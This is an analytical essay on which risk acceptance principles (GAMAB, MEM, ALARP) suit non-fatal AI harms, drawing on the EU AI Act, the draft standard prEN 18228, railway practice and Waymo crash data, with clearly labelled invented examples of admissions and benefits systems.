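# Which risk acceptance principle fits AI harms that are not fatalities

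## Residual risk and the question of when to accept it

A risk acceptance principle is a general rule for deciding how much risk may remain in a system after its makers have added safeguards. Engineers need such rules because safeguards never remove every risk, and somebody has to decide when to stop adding them. The best-known rules come from railways and industrial plants, where the main fear was death. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can kill too, but much of the harm that people expect from them is not fatal, and it is not obvious that the old rules apply to it.

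Suppose a university uses an AI system to screen applications. In this invented example, 5,000 qualified people apply each year, and the first version of the system wrongly rejects 100 of them. The developer retrains it on better data, staff re-read the borderline files, and rejected applicants get a way to appeal. After these changes, 30 people a year still lose a place they should have had. More re-reading would lower that number further but would cost more. Switching the system off would return the work to human readers, who also make mistakes. Someone must have the authority to decide whether the university may go ahead, and that person needs a rule for deciding.

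The EU's 2024 AI law already covers AI that may determine access to education. The European Commission's page *AI Act* lists it among the "high-risk" uses, which can pose serious risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Lawmakers chose to regulate these uses without banning them.

### Risk, harm and what remains

The vocabulary comes from product safety. In *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft usually called prEN 18228 from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, risk has two components: the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. For a qualified applicant in the invented case, the probability is 30 in 5,000, or 0.6%, and the severity is how much losing a university place harms that person. Severity need not be a number, according to a note to the definitions in the sample of the draft at iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*.

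Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards. In the example, safeguards reduced the risk from 2% in the first version to a residual 0.6%. The duty to reduce residual risk falls mainly on the provider, the firm or public body that develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name.

The drafters based their definition of "harm" on ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to safety terms, but removed damage to property and the environment and added interference with fundamental rights. Damage to property, the environment or critical infrastructure still counts, but only when it can lead to an injury or an interference. An interference is any limitation of a fundamental right (the drafters write "impairment of the protection provided"), and it becomes a violation when it has no legal justification. An interference requires no further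 damage, so a stranger who reads someone's personal data without consent interferes with that person's privacy, and covert surveillance is an interference even if the person being watched never finds out.

This choice changes how risk is calculated. A broken machine guard might cause a worker to lose a hand, and the probability in the definition captures that uncertainty. But a system that secretly films everyone on a street interferes with privacy every time it runs, so the probability is 1 and the judgement rests entirely on severity, which has no numerical value.

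In *Risk Assessment*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Haugen and Rausand describe a conflict between wanting to do everything physically possible to remove risk and having limited resources. The level of risk at which people stop reducing it is the risk acceptance criterion, and the general rule from which they derive that level is the risk acceptance principle. For example, the principle that "no member of society should bear a risk above a given level" could lead to a criterion of a maximum individual risk of one in a thousand per year, which Haugen and Rausand give as an example for personnel.

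The Norwegian standard NS 5814 requires analysts to have their criteria before they begin the risk analysis. Otherwise, a developer in the university case could measure 30 wrongful rejections and then set a limit of 35, which would not test whether the risk is acceptable.

A tolerable risk is different from an acceptable one. To tolerate a risk, as Haugen and Rausand explain it, is to live with it for the sake of some benefit while keeping it under review and reducing it where possible. An acceptable risk is one that people will take more or less as it stands. prEN 18228 uses both terms for the level of risk that people accept in a given context on the basis of society's current values, so it loses this distinction. Hardly anyone would call 30 wrongly rejected students acceptable if that meant never thinking about them again, but a good many people might tolerate the 30 for a few years if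 the university kept looking for ways to reduce the number.

The definition also doesn't help anyone find out what society's values are. NS 5814 used almost the same wording but added the values of the enterprise, which perhaps better reflects who usually decides.

### Three rules for stopping

GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, is a French principle for guided transport systems such as railways. It requires a new system to be at least as good overall as an equivalent existing one.

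MEM, or minimum endogenous mortality, comes from Germany and also concerns transport. It starts from the lowest background death rate of any age group, which in developed countries is that of children aged 5 to 15, and allows a new system to add only a small fraction to it.

Tolerability bands, which come from Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, divide risk into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable regions. In the tolerable region, those responsible must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) and may stop only when further reduction would cost far more than it is worth.

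These rules rest on different ideas of what makes a risk fair to impose, and they loosely match three approaches to risk reduction that Haugen and Rausand distinguish. GAMAB fits the approach that assumes risks people already accept, if only implicitly, will stay acceptable. MEM is closer to equality, since it caps the risk that can be added for any individual. ALARP brings in utility by weighing risk reduction against cost, but it also sets an upper limit above which a risk is unacceptable, however much money accepting it would save.

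The rules lead to different questions in the university case. Under GAMAB, one would ask how many qualified applicants the old admissions office wrongly rejected. Under ALARP, one would ask how much it would cost to prevent one more wrongful rejection and how much a place is worth. MEM does not apply, because the harm is not death and wrongful rejection has no natural background rate to compare with.

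Risks of death are much easier to assess because each death counts as one, so only frequency has to be compared. An engineer can add the deaths expected from fire to those expected from collision and get a meaningful total. But suppose the application system wrongly rejects some applicants and also leaks some applicants' files. Without deciding how bad a leaked file is relative to a wrongful rejection, an assessor cannot calculate a total to compare with a limit.

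Measurement is also a practical obstacle. Haugen and Rausand want a risk measure that people can observe and quantify with reasonable certainty, and that is robust against manipulation. A count of deaths meets both criteria fairly well, but a count of wrongly rejected students does not, because students who never enrol have no chance to show that the rejection was a mistake.

### Harms that leave people alive

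Non-fatal injury is the harm most similar to death and the easiest for the existing rules to handle. The Commission's examples of high-risk AI include software in robot-assisted surgery, where a fault could leave a patient with lasting damage. Doctors can usually see such damage and tell when it happened, and they can often trace it to a cause.

Psychological and financial harm are harder to classify. The Commission lists credit scoring that denies someone a loan and software that sorts job applications. Under prEN 18228, lost money is not a harm in its own right. It can count under the rights half of the definition, since the drafters note that an interference may be psychological, societal or economic as well as physical. Psychological harm may also count as damage to health. A purely financial loss that affects nobody's health or rights seems to fall outside the definition.

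Interference with rights includes discrimination, loss of privacy and exclusion from education or public benefits. The wrongly rejected student suffers this kind of harm, but the same decision may also cost her a year's income and make her ill. Counting harms by type risks counting her three times, or overlooking her because each part looks small.

The last category is large-scale harm to infrastructure and institutions, such as a failed power grid or an examination system that the public no longer trusts. The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" covers serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and serious harm to property or the environment, as well as deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. The drafters reproduce this definition almost unchanged. Institutions are less well covered. An earlier description of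 the standard mentioned effects on organisations, the market and society, but the scope of May 2026 covers health, safety and fundamental rights, so damage to a court or a school system counts only insofar as it can be traced to people's health or rights.

### A limit that lawmakers left open

Article 9 of the AI Act obliges providers of high-risk systems to manage risk throughout a system's life. They must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, estimate and evaluate risks (including those from foreseeable misuse), review data collected after release, and adopt risk management measures. Paragraph 5, in the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires that the residual risk from each hazard and the system's overall residual risk be "judged to be acceptable", but it does not specify who makes that judgment or what level of risk is acceptable.

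Other parts of the article narrow the question but do not settle it. Providers must eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", though how strict this requirement is remains disputed. The article covers only risks that a provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through development, design or technical information. Paragraph 8 comes closest to setting a numerical limit. It requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the system's purpose, but the Act does not specify any thresholds. Providers must also consider effects on people under 18, who include many of the applicants a university system would assess.

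Schuett (2022), in *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, read Article 9 in the original proposal as a backup. A system that meets every other requirement, on matters such as data quality and human oversight, will still carry some risk, and Article 9 is meant to make providers find that risk and reduce it to an acceptable level. He also thought the article's requirements were fairly vague and not especially controversial. Both remarks still seem fair, and together they are a little worrying, because they mean that providers must rely on a vague article to address the risks that the more precise requirements miss.

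In the EU, technical standards can supply detail that a law leaves out. Once the Official Journal of the EU has published a harmonised standard, a provider that conforms to it is presumed to comply with the matching legal requirements. The draft standard for risk management, prEN 18228, requires providers to set objective criteria but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", which the law also leaves out.

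They offer a procedure. Management adopts a policy for establishing criteria. The provider then sets criteria for individual residual risks and, separately, for the overall residual risk, and keeps a plan and a file. It tests the system, applies controls in an order of priority, evaluates the remaining risk and continues to collect information after release. Annexes give guidance on evidence for the criteria and on interferences with rights. The provider itself evaluates whether the residual risk is acceptable, taking into account the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which means current good practice and not necessarily the latest research. The definitions also describe consultation with affected people or organisations that represent them as useful when providers define their criteria.

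A decent argument for leaving the level open is that the same standard has to serve surgical software and exam scoring, and no single figure could suit both. But the procedure leaves the judgement to whoever sells the product. Haugen and Rausand warn that when a company weighs safety measures against its own limited costs, after insurance and tax, it often finds that few or none are worth the money. They add that the more common approach is to count costs and benefits for society as a whole. A provider could follow every step of the draft in good faith and still set a limit that rejected applicants would find outrageous.

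The standards bodies also have to make this value judgement. In a document on a complaint about the Commission's handling of AI standards, the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, observed that CEN and CENELEC will have to make "broader discretionary choices" about the appropriate level of safety and rights protection, in addition to technical ones. The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, followed this up on 27 November 2026 by asking for more openness about how these standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

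The text is still a draft. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the committee finalised it in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission. The enquiry, in which national standards bodies gather comments, opened on 7 May 2026. In Finland, SFS (2026) set a deadline of 9 July, while the German enquiry, on DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), ran until 11 November. No result seems to have appeared by early December, and the iTeh Standards catalogue lists the publication date as 30 March 2027.

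CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced an exceptional measure for AI standards that allows them to skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry and defer comments to the next version. If they do this with prEN 18228, providers could be working with the May 2026 wording for some time.

Lawmakers postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, which leaves more time to prepare, partly because CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines for the standards in April and August 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline with an update from October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the date when the rules begin to apply to the high-risk uses in Annex III, which include education. For AI inside regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. By October 2026, only the standard on quality management had come out. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg,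 shows that a separate technical report on assessing effects on fundamental rights was still in preparation in July 2026.

A time extension helps only if someone knows how to set the criteria. On the forum of StandICT.eu, an EU-funded project on technical standards, Prinzie wrote in *Managing the safety, health and fundamental right risks of AI systems* that many methods exist for defining acceptable residual risk to health and safety, but that methods for fundamental rights are lacking. Her example was an AI system that wrongly refuses a student a place. She added that a system's benefits typically cannot compensate for infringing a right. If she is right, this is a serious problem for any rule that trades harm against cost. One participant's view does not prove that no method exists, but when she asked the forum to suggest one, the only reply recommended combining technical, legal and ethical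 perspectives and involving the people affected, without naming a method that would yield a limit.

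## GAMAB: at least as good as what already exists

A developer who cannot say how many wrongful rejections would be acceptable may still know how many there were before. GAMAB makes that number the limit. CENELEC's *Railway applications* (2001), a report on signalling, noted that methods of this type derive a tolerable rate for each hazard from the performance of existing systems, without explicitly calculating the resulting risk. Avoiding that calculation is attractive for harms with no agreed scale, such as a lost university place.

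### The rule in French transport law

Haugen and Rausand quote an English wording that requires the new risk to be "globally at least as good as the one offered by any equivalent existing system". French law uses "at least equivalent" instead of "at least as good", so the principle is also called GAME (*globalement au moins équivalent*). A 2003 decree introduced the duty and a 2017 decree restated it with additions. Article 3 of the 2017 decree protects passengers, operating staff and third parties. STRMTG, the French state's technical service for ski lifts and guided transport, reprints the article in *Principe GAME* (2022) and publishes guides that show engineers how to demonstrate compliance.

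"At least" means that safety must not get worse, so a new tram line that matches the old one satisfies the wording, although Haugen and Rausand read it as a demand for continuous improvement. The 2017 additions create the pressure to improve by requiring designers to take account of advances in good practice since the older system was built. STRMTG also prefers comparison with a recent system, so the limit tends to tighten over time.

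"Globally" means that the comparison is between totals. For each hazard i, let f be how often it harms someone per unit of use (a kilometre, a journey, a decision) and let s be the severity of that harm. The new system passes if

Σ sᵢ × fᵢ(new) ≤ Σ sᵢ × fᵢ(old)

One hazard may therefore increase if others decrease enough to compensate. On a hypothetical tram line, doors injure 20 people and falls injure 10 in every 10 million journeys. On its replacement, doors injure 25 and falls injure 3. If both kinds of injury count equally, the total drops from 30 to 28 and the new line passes. If a door injury counts double, the total rises from 50 to 53 and the new line fails. The weights matter here only because one hazard increased while the other decreased. If both had decreased, the new line would have passed with any weights. A later section discusses how to weigh unlike harms.

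STRMTG restricts what engineers may put into the sum. They may not claim credit for people who switch from cars to the new tram, since that would lower the safety of future trams. They also may not offset a higher risk of collective accidents, such as derailments and fires, with fewer individual ones, such as trams hitting pedestrians. Haugen and Rausand take "globally" to mean that the rule does not consider particular risks, but these restrictions make that reading too broad for French practice. An earlier edition of the guide, STRMTG's *Principe « GAME »* (2011), even had engineers argue their case for each type of accident separately and make trade-offs mainly where a type fell short. STRMTG also doubts that numbers alone can justify the safety of a whole transport system, because too many factors are involved. Few engineers will ever fill in the inequality completely, but it expresses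 the idea behind the rule.

How demanding the rule is depends on which existing system counts as equivalent. In France, the reference system must have run for at least two years without any accident or near-accident that revealed a safety defect. Engineers compare metros with metros and trams with trams, under similar operating conditions. A new system cannot enter service just by matching one with an unsatisfactory safety record. Where no comparable system exists, the French rules for automated road transport allow a separate safety study, according to STRMTG's *Principe « GAME »* (2025). A section below covers AI systems that have no comparable existing system.

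### Injuries on the road

Engineers already use the rule for injuries as well as deaths. STRMTG's *Guide technique relatif à la démonstration « GAME » pour les STRA* (2025) shows how to derive targets for driverless shuttles and lorries from French accident records. On roads other than motorways and national roads, police recorded 10.7 non-fatal injury accidents per 100 million kilometres. The guide multiplies this figure by 3.4 because police records miss many such accidents, which gives about 36, and then by 0.2 to reach a target of roughly 7.

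The last factor means that a driverless system must be five times as safe as average traffic. STRMTG justifies this factor by citing the EU's goals for reducing road casualties and the principle that the system should be compared with a competent and careful driver. Fatal accidents have a separate target of about 1.3 per billion kilometres on the same roads, so engineers don't have to decide how many injuries equal one death. For each class of accident, they add up the expected accidents from every dangerous situation, and the total must not exceed the target.

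In 2017, Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, appointed by the federal transport minister, concluded that licensing automated driving is justifiable only if it promises less harm than human driving. The commission called this a positive balance of risks, and engineers now usually call it a "positive risk balance". The rule is a little stricter than GAMAB, which accepts equal risk. It is also only a necessary condition, so a car could cause less harm overall and still be unacceptable for another reason. The commission put the protection of individuals ahead of utilitarian considerations. For unavoidable accidents, it prohibited offsetting victims against one another, although it thought that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable.

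The best evidence on whether a driverless system can meet such a standard comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths were down by 95%. Injury crashes involving pedestrians were down by 93%, and those involving cyclists by 86%. The smallest reduction Waymo lists for any type of injury crash is 48%, for front-to-rear collisions between vehicles.

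Because the listed harms all fell, Waymo's cars pass GAMAB on city streets whatever weights one chooses. A separate analysis, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covered about 50 million driverless miles and points the same way. The French factor of 0.2 would be a closer call. Waymo's overall injury rate is 0.18 times the human one, but the ratio is 0.29 in Phoenix and 0.35 in Los Angeles. (French and American accident statistics differ too much for this to be more than an illustration.)

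Waymo compares its cars with human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. It also has a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver, but it cannot easily turn the model into a crash rate because nobody records how many miles such people drive. The company warns against treating the comparison as proof that its cars are "safe enough", which it assesses in a separate safety case before release.

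Waymo's human benchmark also leaves out freeways, where its cars have had safety problems. Sataua (2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that three of them entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November 2026. In another incident, a Waymo tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". This was the second halt of the year. The corrections Waymo made after the first, in May, had not stopped its cars from entering work zones.

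Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. If so, these incidents add nothing to the total in the inequality, and a strict application of GAMAB would wrongly ignore them. Three cars running the same software drove into the same closure, which suggests a fault that the whole fleet could repeat, and a road crew in the wrong place would have been in serious danger. French practice has two safeguards for this. A near-accident can disqualify a reference system, and STRMTG warns that meeting an averaged target does not excuse designers from dealing with specific situations that their system handles badly. Among other remedies, it suggests excluding the dangerous conditions from the system's area of use. California did much the same when it closed the freeways to Waymo and left the city streets open.

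Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, gave Sataua another reason for caution. Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the recorded miles were driven by a somewhat different system from the one on the road today.

### A benefits office that passes

On the roads, nearly everyone benefited, but GAMAB does not require gains to be shared that widely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an office decides 100,000 benefit claims a year, one per person, and wrongly refuses 4% of claimants in every group. It then replaces its caseworkers with an AI system that makes fewer mistakes overall, but most of them affect claimants from one minority.

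| Group | Claimants | Wrongful refusals before | Wrongful refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 10,000 | 400 (4%) | 2,000 (20%) |
| Everyone else | 90,000 | 3,600 (4%) | 1,000 (1.1%) |
| Total | 100,000 | 4,000 (4%) | 3,000 (3%) |

The harm is the same kind before and after, so the severities cancel out and only the totals matter. The AI system passes because three per cent is less than four. It would also have a positive risk balance.

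A minority claimant is now five times as likely as before to lose money she is entitled to, and 18 times as likely as a majority claimant. The cause might be training data with few examples of the minority's employment histories. GAMAB would allow far worse systems. An AI that made no mistakes on the majority could wrongly refuse 40% of the minority and still equal the old total of wrongful refusals.

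### Does acceptance carry over?

The case for GAMAB rests on three premises: society accepted the risk of the old system, a risk that society has accepted is acceptable, and the new system's risk is no greater than the old one's. If all three hold, the new risk is acceptable.

The first premise is fairly plausible for roads, because governments publish the number of people killed and injured and the public keeps driving. It is much less plausible for the benefits office, because claimants cannot go elsewhere and probably few of them know the error rate. A tram line's clean record is evidence of safety because a derailment is hard to miss, but an office may have a clean record because nobody counted its errors. If the office hears appeals, it already treats each wrongful refusal as an error to correct, which suggests that society has not accepted these errors.

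An accepted risk is also not necessarily acceptable. People often put up with a risk because nothing better is available, and that reason disappears when something better arrives. The French regulator, STRMTG, seems to agree, at least in practice. If accepted risk were acceptable without further argument, it would have no grounds for setting the road target at a fifth of the risk drivers live with now, or for rejecting a system that matches an unsatisfactory one. The premise is more defensible as a presumption. When people have known about a risk for years and had the power to change it, the fact that they left it alone is some evidence of what they will tolerate. That evidence is weak for a welfare office, where the people who bear the risk have little say in how the office runs.

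The argument breaks down because its third premise is true of the office as a whole but false of the minority. In the first premise, "risk" means the 4% chance of a wrongful refusal that a minority claimant lived with under the old system, while in the third it means the office's total, which has not increased under the new one. To repair the argument, a defender would have to maintain that society had accepted 4,000 wrongful refusals a year no matter who received them, and it is hard to believe that anyone ever accepted that.

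Even the total can mislead, because GAMAB compares harm per unit of use. If the AI is so cheap that the office decides 150,000 claims a year at the same 3% error rate, the office wrongly refuses 4,500 people instead of 4,000, and the AI still passes. This may be fine if the extra 50,000 claimants would otherwise have had no decision at all, but less so if the office is reviewing the same people more often.

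There is a better argument for judging by the total. Someone who did not know which group she belonged to would choose the AI system, since it lowers her chance of a wrongful refusal from 4% to 3%. Rejecting the system also harms people, because the old office wrongly refuses 2,600 more people in the majority than the AI would. Anyone who wants to block the AI should be able to consider that number and still think blocking it is right. But real claimants know which group they are in. The AI does not improve the odds for the 10,000 in the minority, and they can fairly object that other people's gains do not compensate them for a wrongful refusal.

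### Applying the rule group by group

The natural reply is to apply GAMAB to each group separately, so that no group's rate may rise. The French rule is already close to this. STRMTG describes passengers, staff and third parties as three populations towards whom designers must respect the principle, and the ban on offsetting derailments with fewer pedestrian accidents is similar. The AI system fails this group-by-group test because 20% is more than 4%.

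If the office then keeps its caseworkers, it wrongly refuses 1,000 more people a year than the AI would. It could avoid this by letting the AI decide the majority's claims and leaving the minority's to caseworkers. That would produce only 1,400 wrongful refusals, fewer than either system alone, and no group would be worse off than before. But the office would have to give claimants different procedures based on ethnicity, disability or whatever defines the minority. Many people would call that discrimination, even with these results. It would be more attractive to send the system back to the developer until it works for the minority as well, but that takes time and may not succeed.

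Somebody also has to choose the groups. A system may treat women and migrants no worse than before and still treat migrant women worse, so a serious test needs narrow groups, and error rates in small groups are noisy. Suppose the AI's true error rate is 3% for everybody, a clear improvement on 4%. In a group of 100 claimants, chance alone will produce more than four wrongful refusals about 18% of the time. With 20 groups of that size, at least one will almost certainly appear worse off. Waymo illustrates the same difficulty with a school class in which 10 of 20 pupils fail an exam that 30% of the district fails, a difference that is not statistically significant. The office can demand strong evidence before it calls a group worse off, but then it will overlook real harm to small groups, who may need the test most. If the test is applied to individuals instead, nearly every new system fails,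 because it will refuse someone the old one would have paid.

The test also needs data on which group each person belongs to. An office may have good reasons not to hold such records, and collecting them can interfere with privacy.

Finally, a group-by-group test allows existing unfairness to continue. The example made the favorable assumption that the old office had the same 4% error rate for every group. Suppose instead that its caseworkers had wrongly refused 12% of the minority and 3% of everyone else. An AI system that learned from their decisions and reproduced both rates exactly would pass the test for each group and in total. To rule out such a system, the office would need a limit that isn't based on its own past performance, such as a maximum risk for any one person.

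## MEM: adding almost nothing to the background death rate

MEM caps the risk of death that a new system may add for any one person. Railways have used it most, but it has spread to cars. ISO 21448, a standard for the safety of assisted and automated driving, lists MEM among the possible grounds for accepting residual risk, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025).

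### From child mortality to a limit

Haugen and Rausand define endogenous mortality as the yearly rate of deaths due to "technological facts", which include work, machines, transport, do-it-yourself, entertainment and sport. The rate is lowest at ages 5 to 15, and the rule sets this minimum, Rm, at 2 × 10⁻⁴ per person per year, or two deaths a year among 10,000 children. A new transport system must not raise Rm significantly, and may add at most 10⁻⁵, or one death a year among 100,000 people.

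The usual explanation for the step between the two numbers appears in Knochenhauer, Persson and colleagues (2010), in *Comparison of Risk Criteria in Safety-Critical Industries*. Each person lives with 20 technical systems at once, and society accepts a system that contributes no more than 5% of the total risk:

Limit = Rm / 20 = (2 × 10⁻⁴) / 20 = 10⁻⁵ per person per year

Knochenhauer and colleagues do not list the 20 systems. *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving* (Junietz, Steininger and Winner, 2019) also gives the fraction as a twentieth but mentions only "several technical systems". Twenty looks like a convention, and it is convenient because it produces a round number.

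The division also limits only the risk from each system, not the total. One system adds almost nothing, but if 20 new systems each use their full allowance, they add 20 × 10⁻⁵, which is the whole of Rm, and a child's risk of dying doubles.

Sources also disagree about what Rm counts. Knochenhauer and colleagues define endogenous mortality as death from natural causes such as illness, which is nearly the opposite of Haugen and Rausand's definition. The value of Rm seems closer to mortality from all causes, because Junietz and colleagues recompute it from general mortality rates. The difference matters less to a signalling engineer than to anyone who thinks the rule is fair because nature sets the background death rate.

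To apply the limit, an engineer has to convert a system's total risk into a risk per person. *A possible universal approach for risk assessments* (Bianco, Mariani and Schlatter, 2016) describes how the signalling department of the Swiss Federal Railways does this. The department estimates the deaths expected from a hazard and divides them among the people who use the railway heavily, such as commuters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hazard kills 0.3 passengers a year on average and that 50,000 commuters bear all of that risk. Each commuter's annual risk is 0.3 / 50,000, or 6 × 10⁻⁶, which is under the limit. The railway then weighs further safety measures against their cost, whereas it would have to act regardless of cost if the risk were over the limit.

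Engineers often restate the limit as about 10⁻⁹ per hour. This figure is easy to misread because it spreads the yearly allowance over all 8,760 hours of the year. A commuter who spends 500 hours a year on trains uses up the allowance at 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour of travel. Anyone who applied the smaller figure to travelling time would demand a railway more than 17 times safer than the rule requires.

### How far the limit moves

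Junietz and colleagues report that EN 50126, the European railway standard through which many engineers know the rule, based its background rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ on mortality rates from the 1980s. Using the latest rates available to them, they put the limit at about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, a quarter of the traditional value, which implies a background rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵.

Some of that drop may come from their use of mortality at about age 10, the lowest point on the curve, because an average over ages 5 to 15 has to be higher. But child mortality did fall, and a limit based on accidents alone might have fallen further. Deussen, in a doctoral thesis that discusses head injuries, mentions an 88% fall in fatal accidents per 100,000 people between 1970 and 2001, apparently among children. The same fall would reduce a limit of 10⁻⁵ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁶.

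The invented commuters, at 6 × 10⁻⁶, pass under the old figure and fail under the new one, although nothing about their railway has changed. Their line might become unacceptable because doctors got better at treating childhood leukaemia. A defender could reply that as other dangers shrink, the same added risk becomes a larger part of what threatens a person, so people may reasonably mind it more. That is a fair point, but it supports the idea of a moving limit more than the practice of leaving a number from the 1980s in place for decades. (IEC (2025), the international body for electrical standards, has since replaced the 2002 international counterpart of EN 50126.)

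Real railways meet the limit either way. Accidents on the EU's railways killed 750 people in 2024, almost two thirds of whom were on the tracks without permission, according to Eurostat's *Railway safety statistics in the EU* (2025). Spread over roughly 450 million inhabitants, that is 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ per person. If railways exposed every inhabitant to the full 10⁻⁵ that MEM allows, they would kill 4,500 people a year. MEM doesn't limit total deaths, so a risk that is tiny for each person can still kill many people.

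### Injuries and large accidents

Bianco and colleagues report that the annex of EN 50126 treats 10 severe injuries or 100 medium ones as equivalent to one death. Applied to MEM, this conversion gives a limit of 10⁻⁴ severe injuries or 10⁻³ medium injuries per person per year.

The risks of death, severe injury and medium injury must also stay within one combined limit. Suppose a delivery robot exposes each resident of a district to a yearly risk of 2 × 10⁻⁶ for death, 4 × 10⁻⁵ for severe injury and 5 × 10⁻⁴ for medium injury (all invented figures). Each risk is below its own limit. Converted into equivalent risks of death, however, they are 2, 4 and 5 millionths, and their total of 11 millionths exceeds the rule's limit of 10 millionths.

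None of this uses a background rate of injury. Children between 5 and 15 hurt themselves constantly, and the least-injured age group may well be a different one, with a rate that bears no fixed relation to its death rate. So MEM reaches non-fatal injury only through an exchange rate, and a harm that nobody knows how to convert gets no limit. One could decree that 1,000 wrongful refusals of a benefit equal one death, which would allow each person 0.01 of them a year. With 10,000 to a death, the allowance would be 0.1. The mortality tables would contribute very little to either answer. (How to choose such weights is a problem for every rule, and a later section deals with it.)

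A limit on individual risk also doesn't distinguish between people dying separately and dying together. If 10 million people each bear an annual risk of 10⁻⁵, an average of 100 die each year. That could mean 100 accidents a year that each kill one person, or one accident per century that kills 10,000. CENELEC's report on signalling allows for "risk aversion factors" that give more weight to catastrophic outcomes. The Swiss signalling department uses one that multiplies the cost of an accident by 0.8 times the square root of its severity. The factor is 0.8 for a single death and 8 for an accident that kills 100, so each death in the larger accident counts ten times as much.

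The Swiss engineers apply this factor only when they compare costs and benefits, so the individual limit stays at 10⁻⁵. Dividing the limit by the same factor would cut it to about 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ for a system whose accidents each kill 100 people. Bianco and colleagues call the idea of aversion controversial.

### What the rule gets right

Junietz and colleagues point out that MEM does not need an older system for comparison. This is an advantage over GAMAB for a new kind of machine.

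MEM also limits the risk to each person, however much other people gain. A cap for each person would have stopped the invented benefits office from wrongly refusing 20% of a minority, even if the old office had treated the minority just as badly. The limit is the same for a ten-year-old and for an eighty-year-old whose background risk is hundreds of times higher, so MEM doesn't allow more risk for old people on the ground that they have less to lose. In practice there are exceptions, such as the Swiss railway, which allows train drivers a risk of 10⁻⁴, ten times the passenger limit, partly because a driver can do more to prevent an accident.

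Aven (2007), in *On the Ethical Justification for the Use of Risk Acceptance Criteria*, examines the argument that people should not have to bear more than a certain risk, whatever it costs to protect them. He finds that the argument depends on critical assumptions, including that a low accident risk has value in itself and that analysts can measure risk accurately. Risk is already hard to measure for train crashes, and a limit of one in 100,000 would be close to meaningless for a harm whose victims often do not know about it.

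MEM also ignores benefits. Junietz and colleagues cite a road death rate of about 10⁻⁴ per person per year. If driverless cars cut that by 80% (an invented figure), the remaining risk would be 2 × 10⁻⁵, twice the traditional limit, and MEM would reject a change that prevented four in five road deaths. The cars would pass if MEM counted only what they add to the risk people already bear, because they reduce that risk. Haugen and Rausand's wording, that the minimum rate should not rise significantly, allows that reading. But the fixed allowance of a twentieth would then have no effect, and the test would be close to GAMAB.

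### Looking for a background rate of injustice

A version of MEM for other harms would need what mortality more or less provides: a background rate, some reason to regard that rate as nobody's fault, an allowance that can be divided among a known number of systems, and harm that can be summed.

MEM's reference age group is unsuitable for wrongful refusals. Children between 5 and 15 apply for hardly any loans, jobs or benefits, so their rate of wrongful refusal is close to zero, and a limit of one twentieth of that rate would be too. Adult claimants could be the reference group instead. Caseworkers in the benefits office wrongly refused 4% of claimants a year, so the limit would be 0.2%, or 200 in every 100,000 claimants. The AI system's rate of 3% is 15 times this limit.

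A limit of 0.2% may be quite a good target, but the way it is derived is absurd, because an office with a worse record gets a looser limit. If an office had wrongly refused 12% of claimants, the system that replaced it would be allowed to wrongly refuse 0.6%. Offices also mostly learn of a wrongful refusal when somebody appeals, which makes the problem worse. If an office made appeals easier, it would discover more mistakes, its recorded background rate would rise, and the next system would get a looser limit.

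Privacy loss has a different problem, which is that the allowance could grow as surveillance spreads. Child mortality has fallen, so an updated MEM gets stricter. But people have presumably recorded, copied and inferred more about each other without good reason with every new sensor and database, and an allowance tied to how often this happens would rise too. A rate is also an odd way to limit an interference that is certain, such as secret filming in a street. An allowance of 0.002 interferences per person per year would let the camera film each passer-by once in 500 years, which amounts to a ban.

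For discrimination, the allowance depends on which group's background rate one uses. MEM uses the lowest, and the group that suffers least from discrimination may suffer almost none, which would make the allowance practically zero. Many people would welcome that, but a simple ban on discrimination would achieve much the same without a calculation. If one uses the average across groups instead, the allowance is larger in societies that already discriminate more.

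### Why death is a better background

The common problem is that a background rate of injustice consists of wrongs, while natural mortality does not. When a child dies of an illness that no one could have prevented, nobody has failed in a duty to her, so an engineer can compare an added risk with such deaths without approving of anything anyone did. When a caseworker wrongly refuses a claimant, the office has failed to give her something it owed her. Telling her that a new system adds only a twentieth to the mistreatment she already faces uses that mistreatment as an excuse, and the excuse gets stronger as the mistreatment gets worse.

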